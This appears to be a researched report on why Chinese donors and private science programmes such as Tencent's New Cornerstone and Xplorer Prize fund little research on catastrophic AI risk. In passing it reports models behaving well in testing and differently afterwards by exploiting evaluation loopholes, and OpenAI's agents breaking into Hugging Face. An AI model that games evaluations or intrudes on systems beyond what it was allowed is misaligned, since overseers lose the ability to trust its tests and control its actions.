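# Why Chinese Philanthropy and Private Science Funding Do Not Pay for AI Risk Research

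## Who can pay for AI safety research, and what is said to be missing in China

Chinese companies and wealthy individuals give large sums to science, but no Chinese donor is known to fund research on the most serious risks of artificial intelligence at scale. In the United States and Britain, a few private donors paid for most of the early nonprofit groups in the field. Donors matter to a young field because they can fund research on questions that no government has yet asked and no company would profit from answering.

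### What the research is about

Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or programming. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of these systems into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams and the use of AI to help with biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control over a system. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

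Catastrophic AI risk is a narrower category, the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm through misuse or by escaping human control. A scam that uses a cloned voice to steal someone's savings would not qualify, but a model that lets an amateur build a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

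Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Reliability is the hard part. According to the same source, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model may behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

Frontier AI safety research is the wider field of research on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, uses a slightly broader definition in its survey *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which also includes narrow systems with dangerous uses, such as models for bioengineering. The survey's other categories include robustness, which is resistance to disturbance or attack, and interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside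 a model. Chinese researchers do such research. For example, a group at Tianjin University built OpenEval, which tests models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness".

Chinese claims about AI safety are hard to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI uses "AI safety" to mean protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and "AI security" to mean protection of the systems themselves against attack. The two overlap when an attacker tricks a model into helping with a cyberattack or a weapon, but protecting a model's data from theft or leakage is only a security matter. An official, a company or an industry body can therefore announce a programme on *rengong zhineng anquan* (AI safety/security) that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Several influential Chinese industry associations had set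 up safety and security projects by 2024, and Concordia AI found that these dealt mainly with content and data.

Content moderation is the larger source of confusion. Companies that want to offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A filing includes a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 risk categories, and proof that the model handles sensitive questions properly, according to *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The categories include violence and discrimination, but politics is a major focus. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies spend the "overwhelming majority" of their compliance hours on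 political and social content.

None of that is frontier AI safety research, but the same Chinese label covers both, so figures for the money involved are easy to misread. BotSmart, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, has put the country's "AI safety market" at more than 89 billion yuan in 2024. ChinaTalk, which quotes the figure, considers the numbers inflated. Even an accurate total would be almost useless for estimating spending on catastrophic risk.

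### Four sources of money

Research money can come from the state, an AI company's own budget, customers who buy a service, or philanthropy. Each payer wants something different in return, which affects which questions researchers can ask.

A state pays for public goals as the government defines them. In China, the State Council's regulations on the National Natural Science Fund (*国家自然科学基金条例*, 2024) require the country's main fund for basic research to follow the centralised leadership of the Communist Party and to serve the frontiers of science, the economy, major national needs and public health. Scientists choose what to apply for and compete under peer review, but officials select projects in line with a development plan and yearly guides. An unusual topic can win money, though it has a better chance if it already appears in a guide.

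The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which runs this fund, is a state agency, not a charity as its English name suggests. NSFC says it was established in 1986 as an institution directly under the State Council, China's cabinet, to administer a central-government fund. The Ministry of Science and Technology has managed NSFC since 2018. The NSFC budget for 2025 lists about 59.9 billion yuan from the general public budget. The fund can also receive private money. Xinhua's *China revises regulations concerning use of natural science fund* (2024) mentions joint funding with enterprises, and the regulations also encourage donations, but all of the fund's money comes under state budget management. In Chinese law, a charitable foundation is a *jijinhui*, a registered nonprofit legal person that holds donated money and spends it on charitable purposes. An NSFC grant for alignment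 research is therefore state funding, and counting it as a charitable gift would hide the absence of donors.

AI companies pay their own researchers because they expect the work to improve their products, or at least make them fit to release. This can produce good science. Concordia AI counted a team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among China's 11 key safety research groups in 2024, although the staff who did the relevant work were based in the United States. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, listed one of the team's papers, on making language models "unlearn" things, among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. Still, the employer chooses the agenda and can close the team. Paying such a team is also a business cost rather than corporate philanthropy, which would be, for example, a donation from ByteDance's funds to a university laboratory with no financial return.

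Customers in China usually pay for AI safety services to satisfy the regulator. ChinaTalk obtained quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) from online vendors who prepare a company's regulatory filing, some of whom promise a refund if the application fails. RealAI, a more serious firm that tests and secures models for clients, often publishes good research and offers work on interpretability and loss of control. Client fees can therefore fund some frontier research. The amount depends on what clients have to buy, and Chinese regulators have so far seldom pressed companies about weapons misuse or misaligned models.

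Philanthropy is private money that a person, family, foundation or company gives for a public purpose with no financial return. Because donors want progress on a cause, they can fund work that would embarrass a company or would not interest a government ministry. Stan (2026) gives a recent example in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated their behaviour. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a specialist grantmaker whose staff study a field and choose grants in it on donors' behalf. A company could have hired its own investigator, but that investigator would have depended on the company for the fee.

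Donors also have interests. According to Stan, the next wave of this funding depends on AI companies listing on the stock market, so the people who pay for scrutiny of the industry may owe their fortunes to it.

### What exactly is said to be missing

The claim under study is that no Chinese donor is known to fund frontier AI safety research at scale. "Known" limits the claim to public evidence, and Chinese safety groups publish little about their funding, so failing to find a donor does not prove that none exists. "At scale" has no agreed threshold, but any sensible one would exclude a student prize or the cost of a conference and include funding a research team for several years.

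The claim also runs together three absences that can come apart:

1. No dedicated funder: no Chinese foundation or grantmaker has AI risk as a standing area of work, as Coefficient Giving does.

2. No sizeable grants to anyone: no Chinese donor has made a large gift for this research, even to a university or a state-backed laboratory.

3. No donor-supported independent organisations: no body outside the state, the universities and the AI developers that sets its own research agenda on AI risk lives on Chinese donations.

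Suppose a technology founder gave a Beijing university 100 million yuan for an alignment centre. This would disprove the claim that there are no sizeable grants, but China would still have no dedicated funder and no independent organisation funded by donations. A modest donation that kept a five-person institute open would disprove only the claim about independent organisations.

These kinds of funding also differ in how strongly a lack of public records suggests that they do not exist. A dedicated funder needs a name, staff and applicants, so it would be hard to overlook. A large gift to a university may be recorded simply as part of a broader donation for "artificial intelligence" or "basic science". Support for a small group may leave no public trace, particularly if donor and recipient both prefer to keep it private.

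Independent organisations do exist in China. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with two of Concordia AI's staff, introduces their employer as "an independent Beijing-based organization". But it is uncertain whether Chinese donors fund any of these organisations.

### Corvino's argument, and the billionaires

The recent debate owes much to an essay that Nick Corvino published in ChinaTalk in October 2026. Corvino, who used to live in Beijing, argues that the main bottleneck is "not ideological but material". He met plenty of talented people there who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. Outside underfunded doctoral study and a handful of posts, they had nowhere to do it, and people around them expected them to find a "real" job. Corvino thinks two common accounts miss this practical situation, though he grants that there is evidence for both.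 In one, the Chinese are techno-optimists by nature, and their government regards talk of doom as Western paranoia or a ploy to hold China back. In the other, China has lately been won over to AI safety, and proponents of this view treat each new speech by Xi Jinping on controlling AI as confirmation.

Others defend the view he opposes. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report by Lily Kuo, attributes this scepticism to culture and state control. Kuo writes that many people in China find warnings of an AI apocalypse remote and distinctly Western, and that Beijing could respond to a rogue system by shutting it down and rounding up those responsible. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, takes a middle position in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting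 America's Version of It*. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem.

Corvino's evidence most directly concerns researchers. If capable people want to do the work but cannot find a salary, then indifference among scientists is at most part of what holds the field back. However, his witnesses are people he happened to meet, and people who seek out a foreigner interested in AI safety are unlikely to be typical graduates. Donors may hold back because the law makes such gifts difficult, or because they do not believe in the risk. Corvino gives the legal explanation, citing two 2016 laws on charities and foreign nonprofits. If the reason is disbelief, ideology would still matter, but through donors rather than scientists. A lack of concern may therefore be one cause of the lack of funds.

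The absence of such funding looks odd given the size of Chinese fortunes. Corvino cites Forbes's 2026 count of 539 billionaires in China, worth $2.2 trillion together, against 989 in the United States, worth $8.4 trillion. He says "one or two" of China's billionaires could finance a sizable funding ecosystem if they became seriously interested. The figures support this. NDTV reports that Forbes puts the fortune of China's richest person, the ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming, at $69.3 billion, and a grant the size of Redwood's would take about one two-thousandth of that. Billionaire counts vary by source, but a lack of money is not the constraint on either the Forbes or the Hurun list. Forbes lists Hong Kong's 71 billionaires separately, while the Hurun list of March 2026, which Luxury Tribune covered, has China ahead of the United States by 1,110 to 1,000.

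If "one or two" donors can make a field, chance has a lot to do with whether a country gets them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two of the 989 American billionaires had become major funders of AI safety. At the same rate, China's 539 would produce about one, and the chance of their producing none would be roughly one in three. With five American funders, that chance falls to about one in fifteen. The calculation deserves little weight because it assumes that each billionaire decides alone, whereas donors persuade each other and grantmakers recruit them. But it is a reason not to assume that the absence of a Chinese funder has a specifically Chinese explanation.

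Corvino says that independent Chinese AI safety has "basically no money". This is an informed observer's judgement rather than a measurement, and the phrase could describe anything from no funding at all to several million yuan. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that the available research and donation figures do not show how much independent groups receive. Corvino's remark does not cover universities, where Concordia AI found most of the key research groups in 2024.

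## What private donors to Chinese science pay for

Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan ($20.6 billion) in 2023, of which 14.6 billion (9.65%) was for scientific research. Research ranked fourth, after healthcare with 55.5 billion yuan (36.73%), education with 37.5 billion (24.86%) and social services with 24.8 billion (16.45%), and received more than twice as much as emergency relief. The figures come from *Giving China 2024*, a report by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data, a firm that collects charity data. Liu (2025) summarised the report for China Daily in *Chinese charitable donations total 151b in 2023*.

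These donations are a small part of Chinese research money. Central and local governments spent 145 billion yuan on basic research in the same year, according to Finance Ministry data in Nature's *Why China's philanthropists are digging deep for research*. The comparison is rough because donations counted as "scientific research" may include money for applied work or buildings. The donations are still large by the standards of AI safety. One per cent of them would be about $20 million, more than half of the grant that supports Redwood Research.

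### Companies give most of the money

Companies gave 115.6 billion yuan of the 2023 total, or 76.58%. Individuals gave 33.9 billion, or 22.42%, and other donors the remaining 1.5 billion.

Americans gave about 27 times as much in the same year. The Giving USA Foundation's *Giving USA 2024* (2024) estimated the American total at $557.16 billion, and it had grown to $617 billion by 2025, according to WSLS's *Donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025*. Most of the gap is in personal giving. The Colorado Secretary of State's *2024 Annual Report on Charitable Solicitations in Colorado* (2024) reproduces the Giving USA breakdown, in which individuals gave $374.4 billion (67%) and companies $36.55 billion (7%). At China Daily's exchange rate, Chinese individuals gave about $4.6 billion, roughly one-eightieth of what American individuals gave, and Chinese companies gave about $15.8 billion,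 more than two-fifths of what American companies gave.

These ratios are approximate. *Giving China* covers what social organisations and the Red Cross Society of China received, so it presumably misses gifts made directly to other recipients. Donations from a company and its founder are also hard to separate, in China as elsewhere, because a founder can give shares, personal cash or the company's money. But the general contrast is well established. The Diplomat's *2024 Was a Dismal Year for Chinese Philanthropy* (2025) also reports that companies provide most donations in China, while individuals dominate giving in Europe and North America.

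Chinese giving has shrunk since then, though the size of the drop depends on the survey. The *Charity Blue Book*, another survey of the sector, shows four years of decline, which Caixin's *China’s Charitable Giving Declines Amid Wobbly Economy and Fraud Scandals* (2026) attributes to economic pressure and a loss of public trust. Donations fell from a peak of 153.4 billion yuan in 2020 to 126 billion in 2024, according to Caixin's *China’s Corporate Giving Falls as Philanthropy Shifts Beyond Cash* (2026). The drop in 2024 was 8.7%, which implies about 138 billion yuan for 2023. The *Giving China* figure for 2023 is 13 billion yuan higher, so the two surveys evidently count different things.

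A single gift also distorts the figures for 2023. Caixin's *China's Charities Contract for First Time as Donors Turn to Universities* (2026) reports that the China Primary Health Care Foundation received a non-cash donation from overseas that year worth 23.6 billion yuan. Chinese foundations' donation income fell 15% in 2024, from 128.57 billion to 108.8 billion yuan, but excluding that gift, it rose slightly. Cash donations still fell by 12%. If *Giving China* counted the same gift, healthcare's lead in 2023 came partly from that one donation, and research's share of the remaining donations was closer to 11.5%.

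### Record gifts to universities

Universities have done well while other charities struggled. Their foundations received 12.17 billion yuan from single gifts of at least 10 million yuan in 2024, up from 5.25 billion in 2023. The 2024 total was the highest since systematic tracking began in 2015, according to Caixin's *Mega Donations Push China’s University Fundraising to Historic High* (2026), which draws on a report by the consultancy Mingshandao. The foundations' income from gifts of all sizes rose from 14.96 billion yuan in 2022 to 20.69 billion in 2024.

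A few very large gifts account for much of this. Yu Renrong, who founded the chip company Will Semiconductor, topped the list of donors with 2.65 billion yuan. With money from affiliated entities, his pledge totalled 5.26 billion yuan, more than half of what Tencent has promised for its main science programme over a decade. Most of it is for building the Eastern Institute of Technology, a new university in Ningbo. Lei Jun, the co-founder of the smartphone maker Xiaomi, gave 1.3 billion yuan to Wuhan University in November 2023. According to Caixin's *Major Public Universities Pocket Lion's Share of Education Donations in China* (2024), this was the largest cash gift a mainland university had received from a single former student.

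Annual totals therefore vary widely. Caixin's *Which Universities and Disciplines Are the Winners* (2024) reports that both the number of large gifts and the money received fell in 2022 and 2023. University foundations took in 471 gifts of at least 10 million yuan over those two years. New pledges still passed 10 billion yuan for the first time in 2022. Donors often pay a pledge over several years, so a pledge made in one year may first appear in the accounts of a later year.

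These gifts make it harder to count private money for AI research. A donation to a computer science department could count as education or as scientific research, and a gift to build a campus may end up paying for research that the donor never specified. If Yu's university later hires an alignment specialist, his money will have supported alignment even though he didn't choose it. Programmes that publish their fields and rules are easier to assess, and Tencent pays for two of the largest.

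### Tencent's New Cornerstone programme

In 2022 Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, pledged 10 billion yuan over ten years to support basic research by outstanding scientists. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *New Cornerstone Investigator Program* (2022), a notice to the university's staff, adds that Tencent would look into setting up a long-term, self-sustaining fund. The pledge averages a billion yuan a year, equal to about 7% of what Chinese donors gave for scientific research in 2023.

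The New Cornerstone Science Foundation, set up in Shenzhen, runs the programme. It operates as a charity, with a committee in charge of its programmes, according to China Development Brief's *Tencent invests $1.4 billion in scientific research foundation*. The foundation called itself China's largest non-governmental, non-profit funder of scientific research in *New Cornerstone Investigator Program* (2024), a presentation at the University of Hong Kong.

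The programme's first call for applications (2022) describes it as led by scientists, funded by Tencent and independently run. Technology Times, a Pakistani outlet, reports that the China Association for Science and Technology, the official national body for scientific societies, directs the programme. Neither the call nor the foundation's presentation mentions the association, so it is unclear how much influence the state has through it, if any.

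The New Cornerstone Science Foundation says it supports "people, not projects". According to Zhang, in *Tencent launches US$1.5 billion fund to give Chinese scientists freedom*, most Chinese scientists in basic research have to compete for money project by project, which critics say limits creativity. New Cornerstone investigators instead receive a steady income and can change topics. The foundation sets no performance targets or deadlines for results. Experimental scientists can receive up to 5 million yuan a year for five years, and theorists up to 3 million. Those who pass an evaluation at the end can be funded for another five years.

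The foundation evidently expects to renew most of its five-year awards. It aims to support 200 to 300 scientists with its 10 billion yuan, but a single award costs at most 25 million yuan, so the money could fund at least 400 awards. Ten years of support costs 30 million to 50 million yuan a person, so the money would fund about 200 to 330 people, which is close to the target.

Selection works as follows:

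1. Scientists apply for themselves or their institution nominates them. The 2022 call required applicants to be under 55, to work full-time in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, and to have supervised doctoral students for at least five years. Nationality does not matter.

2. Applicants submit their record and a plan for future research. The foundation tells reviewers to give significant weight to originality and the potential for a breakthrough.

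3. Separate groups of reviewers conduct three rounds of selection, including peer review and an interview. About 600 scientists from China and abroad take part in all.

4. The chairs of the review panels can give borderline candidates a second chance if they have shown talent. The foundation calls these people "dark horses".

The programme planned 60 places in its first year and filled 58 of them in January 2023. A second cohort of 46 that October brought the total to 104, according to Science and Technology Daily's *46 Scientists from China Get Social Funding for Basic Research* (2023). Chen Juhong, a Tencent vice-president, said at the time that the programme should use the flexibility of private money to supplement government support.

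#### What the two fields allow

New Cornerstone funds two fields: mathematics and physical sciences, and biological and biomedical sciences. Neither name suggests AI, but the 2022 call leaves some room for it. The call defines the physical sciences as physics, chemistry and those areas of theoretical computer science with no immediate prospect of industrial use. Its sub-fields also include probability and statistics, data science, and neurobiology and cognitive psychology, and the lists for both fields end with "other". The second cohort's subjects ranged from quantum-enhanced optical telescopes to perennial rice, according to CGTN's *Basic Science in China* (2023).

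A theorist who studies what can be proved about the behaviour of learning systems could therefore apply under theoretical computer science. Little in the published rules would prevent such a person from receiving up to 15 million yuan (about $2.1 million) over five years to work on a question central to alignment, such as when good behaviour in training guarantees good behaviour later.

Experimental work on current AI models fits the programme much less well. Testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen is applied computer science with possible commercial uses, and the sub-field list doesn't include machine learning or software engineering. The programme encourages interdisciplinary research, so a laboratory could present such work as a combination of computing and microbiology, which are both on the list. But it would still have to persuade reviewers that the project is basic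 science. Ma Huateng, Tencent's chairman and chief executive, has said that the foundation should support basic research rather than fields close to application.

The freedom to change topic might matter more than the wording of the fields. An established mathematician or neuroscientist who became worried about AI could presumably move into alignment mid-award without asking for new money. But the programme can do very little for people who start out in AI safety. The requirement of five years as a doctoral supervisor rules out most young researchers and nearly everyone at independent organisations, which do not usually train doctoral students.

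The 2025 call, in NYU Shanghai's *2025 New Cornerstone Investigator Program* (2025), kept the same two fields, the same amounts and the restriction on computer science with immediate industrial uses. It offered 35 places, down from the 60 planned in 2022, and reserved six for men under 40 and women under 43. It also barred people who hold senior administrative posts at their university or institute. Applicants could now count a role equivalent to doctoral supervisor, which might help scientists outside universities, though the notice does not specify which roles qualify.

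In February 2025 Tencent also donated 500 million yuan to the state agency NSFC to support basic research led by young researchers with doctorates. Preference goes to women and to researchers in the western regions or in the area around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Xinhua's *China's science foundation receives 500-mln-yuan donation to aid young researchers* (2025). Tencent apparently did not specify what they should study.

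### The Xplorer Prize

Tencent's other large programme, the Xplorer Prize, gives less to each person but covers more subjects. Ma Huateng and 14 scientists started it in 2018, according to China Daily, and the New Cornerstone Science Foundation now funds and runs it (Crockett, 2026, *Three scholars from SUSTech win “THE XPLORER PRIZE”*). Each winner receives 600,000 yuan a year for five years, a total of 3 million yuan (about $420,000), and can spend it on anything.

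The Xplorer Prize works more like a fellowship than a prize. Reviewers give an applicant's five-year plan more weight than past achievements, according to the New Cornerstone Science Foundation's *THE XPLORER PRIZE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The foundation selects up to 50 people a year and had supported 397 by August 2026, according to Peking University's *8th Xplorer Prize Winners Announced* (2026). Their promised awards total almost 1.2 billion yuan.

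Men can apply up to the age of 45 and women up to 48. All applicants need a doctorate and a full-time job in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. The foundation also offers one place in each field to younger scientists, men up to 35 and women up to 38, but will leave it empty if nobody is good enough.

The New Cornerstone Science Foundation invites experts, whose names it keeps secret, to each nominate one new candidate a year for the XPLORER Prize. Scientists can also apply directly with three referees. In *THE XPLORER PRIZE 2025 Application Guideline* (2025), the foundation tells all applicants to follow the law on biosecurity and information security and to leave sensitive information out of their applications. Chinese and foreign experts then review the candidates in three rounds, the last of which includes an interview.

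Computing is eligible. The ten fields are:

- mathematics and physics
- chemistry and new materials
- astronomy and earth sciences
- life sciences
- medical science
- information and electronics
- energy and environmental protection
- advanced manufacturing
- transport and architecture
- interdisciplinary research at the scientific frontier

NYU Shanghai's *2025 XPLORER PRIZE* (2025) lists the same ten fields. AI researchers have won in the information field, among them Wang Guangyu, who works on applying AI to medical treatment. The prize covers frontier technology as well as basic science, so an experiment on a language model would not be too applied to qualify.

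The interdisciplinary field is even broader. The New Cornerstone Science Foundation's *“科学探索奖”常见问题解答（2026 年）* (2026), an FAQ for applicants, says it is for people who combine disciplines to solve an important and complex problem, or who use the methods of one discipline to study a question in another. A computer scientist who used methods from psychology to study deception in AI models would seem to meet that description. Reviewers might still judge the research unoriginal or prefer another candidate.

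The Xplorer Prize's rules also accept researchers from private companies, and they do not exclude staff of independent organisations who have a doctorate and meet the other conditions. This makes its eligibility rules more open than New Cornerstone's. However, the prize still pays individuals, and 600,000 yuan a year would cover one or two salaries but not an institute.

Finding qualified reviewers could be difficult in a field as small as frontier AI safety. The foundation does not let reviewers assess anyone from their own institution or anyone they have published with in the past five years, and a reviewer with a former student among the candidates must withdraw from the whole round. Concordia AI counted only 11 key safety research groups in China in 2024, so many of the people best able to judge a Chinese alignment researcher may be that researcher's colleagues, co-authors or rivals.

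A change this year should help a little with that. According to the New Cornerstone Science Foundation's application guideline, *“科学探索奖”申报指南（2026 年）* (2026), more international experts will take part in reviews, including people not of Chinese descent, and applications must be in both Chinese and English. A new rule also makes anyone who fails in three consecutive years from 2026 onwards wait at least a year before applying again.

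### Other prizes and institutes

The Future Science Prize rewards work scientists have already done. A group of scientists and entrepreneurs established it in 2016, according to Yicai Global's *China's Future Science Prize Honors Scientists for Advances in Cell Biology, Materials*. It has separate awards for life science, physical science, and mathematics and computer science. Each is worth $1 million, according to The Standard's *Four mainland scholars honored with*.

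The Future Science Prize has a single award for mathematics and computer science, and mathematicians often win it. This year's winner, Xinyi Yuan of Peking University, was honoured for contributions to arithmetic geometry, the use of geometry to study equations in whole numbers (Future Science Prize, 2026). In an earlier year the award went to He Kaiming, Sun Jian, Ren Shaoqing and Zhang Xiangyu for research on deep neural networks, which The Standard's *Eight sweep 'Nobel Prize of China' awards* credits with propelling the development of AI. Private Chinese donors have therefore rewarded first-rate AI research after it was done. The prize is unlikely to help a new field get started, because scientists need other funding to do the work that wins it. Hong Kong's older Shaw Prize, which the film producer Run Run Shaw established in 2002, has the same limitation. It also selects by invitation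 only, according to BriefGlance's *Shaw Prize 2026 Honors Pioneers of Cancer Cures and Cosmic Origins* (2026).

Chen Tianqiao, who made his money in online games, and his wife Chrissy Luo chose a single subject instead, brain research. They plan to give it $1 billion, two-thirds of their fortune by Forbes's estimate, according to Le Monde (2025). By comparison, the European Commission's Human Brain programme, which began in 2013, received a little over half a billion euros. The couple set up the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute to coordinate their giving, and it has funded work on brain-machine interfaces that use ultrasound. Of the donors surveyed here, they come closest to the kind of funder that AI safety lacks in China, one who personally chooses a field, commits a large part of a fortune to it and builds an organisation to spend the money.

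| Programme | Donor | Sum | Fields | How the money reaches scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Cornerstone investigators | Tencent | 10 billion yuan over ten years; up to 5 million a year each | Mathematics and physical sciences, including theoretical computer science; biology and biomedicine | Application or nomination, then three rounds of review by scientists |
| Xplorer Prize | Tencent, through the New Cornerstone Science Foundation | 3 million yuan each, for up to 50 people a year | Ten fields, including information and electronics, and interdisciplinary research | Application or nomination, then three rounds of review by scientists |
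| Gift to the state's natural science foundation | Tencent | 500 million yuan | Basic research by young scientists | Through the state agency |
| Future Science Prize | A group of scientists and entrepreneurs | $1 million per award | Life science; physical science; mathematics and computer science | Prizes for past work |
| Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute | Chen Tianqiao and Chrissy Luo | $1 billion planned | Brain research | Through the couple's own institute |
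| Eastern Institute of Technology, Ningbo | Yu Renrong and affiliated entities | 5.26 billion yuan pledged | A whole university | Through the university's construction and budget |

Some large donors are missing from this list because details of their programmes are unconfirmed. The most important is He Xiangjian, founder of the appliance maker Midea, whose science fund reportedly names AI and climate as its subjects. That would set it apart from every programme in the table, though "AI" could mean anything from factory robots to alignment. The World Laureates Association Prize, Alibaba's DAMO award for young scientists and the donor-founded universities Westlake and Fuyao may also differ from the pattern.

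These programmes mainly fund basic science, especially mathematics, physics and the life sciences. Three list computing as an eligible field, alongside other subjects. None of the published field lists mentions AI safety, but they leave out most specialisms, and both Tencent programmes would still accept at least some technical work on alignment. Applicants would need to convince a panel of scientists that the work is original and important, which may be harder in a field that few of the panel know.

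Research on how governments and companies should manage AI risk has much poorer prospects of funding. Apart from the Xplorer Prize's interdisciplinary category, the fields these programmes list are all in natural science, medicine, mathematics or engineering, not law, economics or public policy. A Chinese lawyer who wanted to study how two countries might verify an agreement on dangerous AI models, for example, could not apply to New Cornerstone. The money also goes to individual scientists, universities, the state agency or the donors' own institute, and no programme in the table is designed to pay a small independent organisation's rent and salaries.

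## Whether any Chinese gifts count as funding for AI risk research

Tencent's rules leave room for alignment research, but that does not show that any money has reached it. Chinese companies and donors do pay for a good deal of work that sits close to AI safety. A payment counts against the claimed absence only if it meets three criteria:

1. The money is a gift. The giver receives no financial return, no share in the results and no service in exchange.

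2. The giver is Chinese and private, meaning a person, family, foundation or company from mainland China or Hong Kong. State bodies and foreign donors do not qualify.

3. The work addresses severe risk from advanced AI. The donor's motive doesn't matter here, so an unrestricted gift qualifies if the recipient spends it on alignment.

The third criterion is the hardest to apply. *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's 2024 survey, counts resistance to attack as frontier safety if the model under study is a frontier model. It also counts watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI output) and deepfake detection. This definition is generous, since a watermark does little to stop a system from escaping human control. A stricter definition would include only work on dangerous capabilities, misuse for mass harm or loss of control.

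### Prizes for researchers on secure AI

The Xplorer Prize is the strongest candidate. Shen Chao of Xi'an Jiaotong University was one of its 49 winners in 2024. China Daily's *Two XJTU scientists win 2024 Science Exploration Award* (2024) gives his subject as "trustworthy, secure, and controlled intelligent systems".

His prize meets the first two criteria, because Tencent pays for it through a foundation and winners can spend the 3 million yuan on anything. Whether it meets the third depends on what Shen does with the money. "Controlled" could refer to keeping an advanced AI system within the limits its operators set, but engineers also use the word for power grids and factory machines, and a list of more than 180 papers could include both kinds of work.

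Suppose Shen spent a year's prize money testing whether language models resist hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in them. Concordia AI would count that as frontier safety research, so Tencent would have funded some without having chosen to. This would refute the claim that no Chinese donor has ever funded such work, but the prize is too small to refute the claim about funding at scale.

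Other prizewinners are weaker examples. Du Bo, a computer scientist, won the Xplorer Prize in 2025 for contributions to artificial intelligence in general, according to Wuhan University's *Professor Du Bo wins 2025 Xplorer Prize* (2025). The work of Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University is more closely related to safety. His research group worked with the company RealAI to test how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V withstood image-based attacks. The group also developed a way to attack systems in which several AI agents work together. Both studies appear in Concordia AI's survey.

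Zhu was one of ten scientists to receive a Tan Kah Kee Young Scientist Award in 2024, his for information sciences (Tsinghua University, 2024). The award is not a grant for safety research just because Zhu has done some, particularly since he is well known for other work. Zhu is also Tsinghua's Bosch AI Professor. If Bosch, a German company, pays for that post, the money fails the second criterion however he uses it.

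### Research funds that companies run with scientific societies

The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society for computer scientists, runs research funds with several technology companies. The terms are closer to those of a research contract than those of a gift, although the funds resemble philanthropy in some ways. Academics apply, experts review the proposals, and the winners are often young.

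Tencent and CCF started the Rhino-Bird fund in 2013. In its call for applications, CCF (2023) offered 150,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $21,000 to $28,000) for each of 20 to 30 one-year projects. Applicants had to choose one of 28 set topics. The author, the university and Tencent jointly own a project's results, including papers, patents and source code. By 2025 the fund had produced more than 1,100 papers and 390 patent applications, and companies had tested and applied results on industrial platforms, according to HKUST's *Prof. Anyi RAO receives 2025 CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund* (2025).

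Tencent therefore gets something for its money, and the fund fails the first criterion. A topic on large-model safety would not change that.

Baidu asks more of the researchers it funds. Its call for proposals selects applicants partly on their ability to work with the company's PaddlePaddle software and Ernie models (CCF, 2024). Winners receive 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, share ownership of the results with Baidu and report on their experience using the platform. Most projects must also release at least one open-source result, which gives the public some benefit, but Baidu is still partly paying academics to adopt and improve its products.

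NSFOCUS, a cybersecurity company, named AI security as one of four priorities for its fund, alongside data security, cloud security, and attack and defence. Some of that work, such as a study of attacks on a frontier model, could meet the third criterion under Concordia AI's definition. But CCF (2024) told reviewers to consider market prospects and fit with products, and required winners to sign confidentiality documents. The minimum grant was 80,000 yuan, or about $11,000.

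Zhipu, which develops large models, ran an earlier fund to help more academics afford research on them. The fund offered 100,000 to 200,000 yuan per project, plus computing power that another company sponsored (CCF, 2022). The suggested subjects included image generation, automatic coding and dialogue. These are ways to make models more useful, so they fail the third criterion.

One could reasonably call a fund half charitable even if the company shares ownership of the results. Tencent's whole 2023 round cost at most 6 million yuan (about $840,000), which is very little for a company of its size, and the researchers still publish. But even if all these payments counted as gifts, few would be for research on severe risk, as Ant Group's latest fund illustrates.

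### A worked example: Ant Group's 26 topics

Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, invited applications in June 2026 for a fund it runs with the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. The fund covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Many warnings about catastrophic risk concern such systems. Each project receives 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) for a year, with a chance of renewal.

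NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026) lists all 26 topics. Sorted by their titles, they fall roughly into these groups:

| Purpose of the research | Topics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI agents | 10 | Planning and reasoning in coding tasks |
| Models for images, sound and documents | 6 | Converting speech into singing |
| Products for a particular use | 5 | Automated bidding for advertisements |
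| Training and computing efficiency | 3 | Faster data storage |
| Fewer factual errors | 1 | Suppressing hallucinations in research systems |
| Control of AI agents | 1 | A framework for evaluating controllability |

Some of the titles are misleading. "Cross-modal alignment" means matching a model's representation of text with its representation of images, not making the model do what people intend. One topic is "controllable" generation of infographics, which presumably means that a user can adjust the picture.

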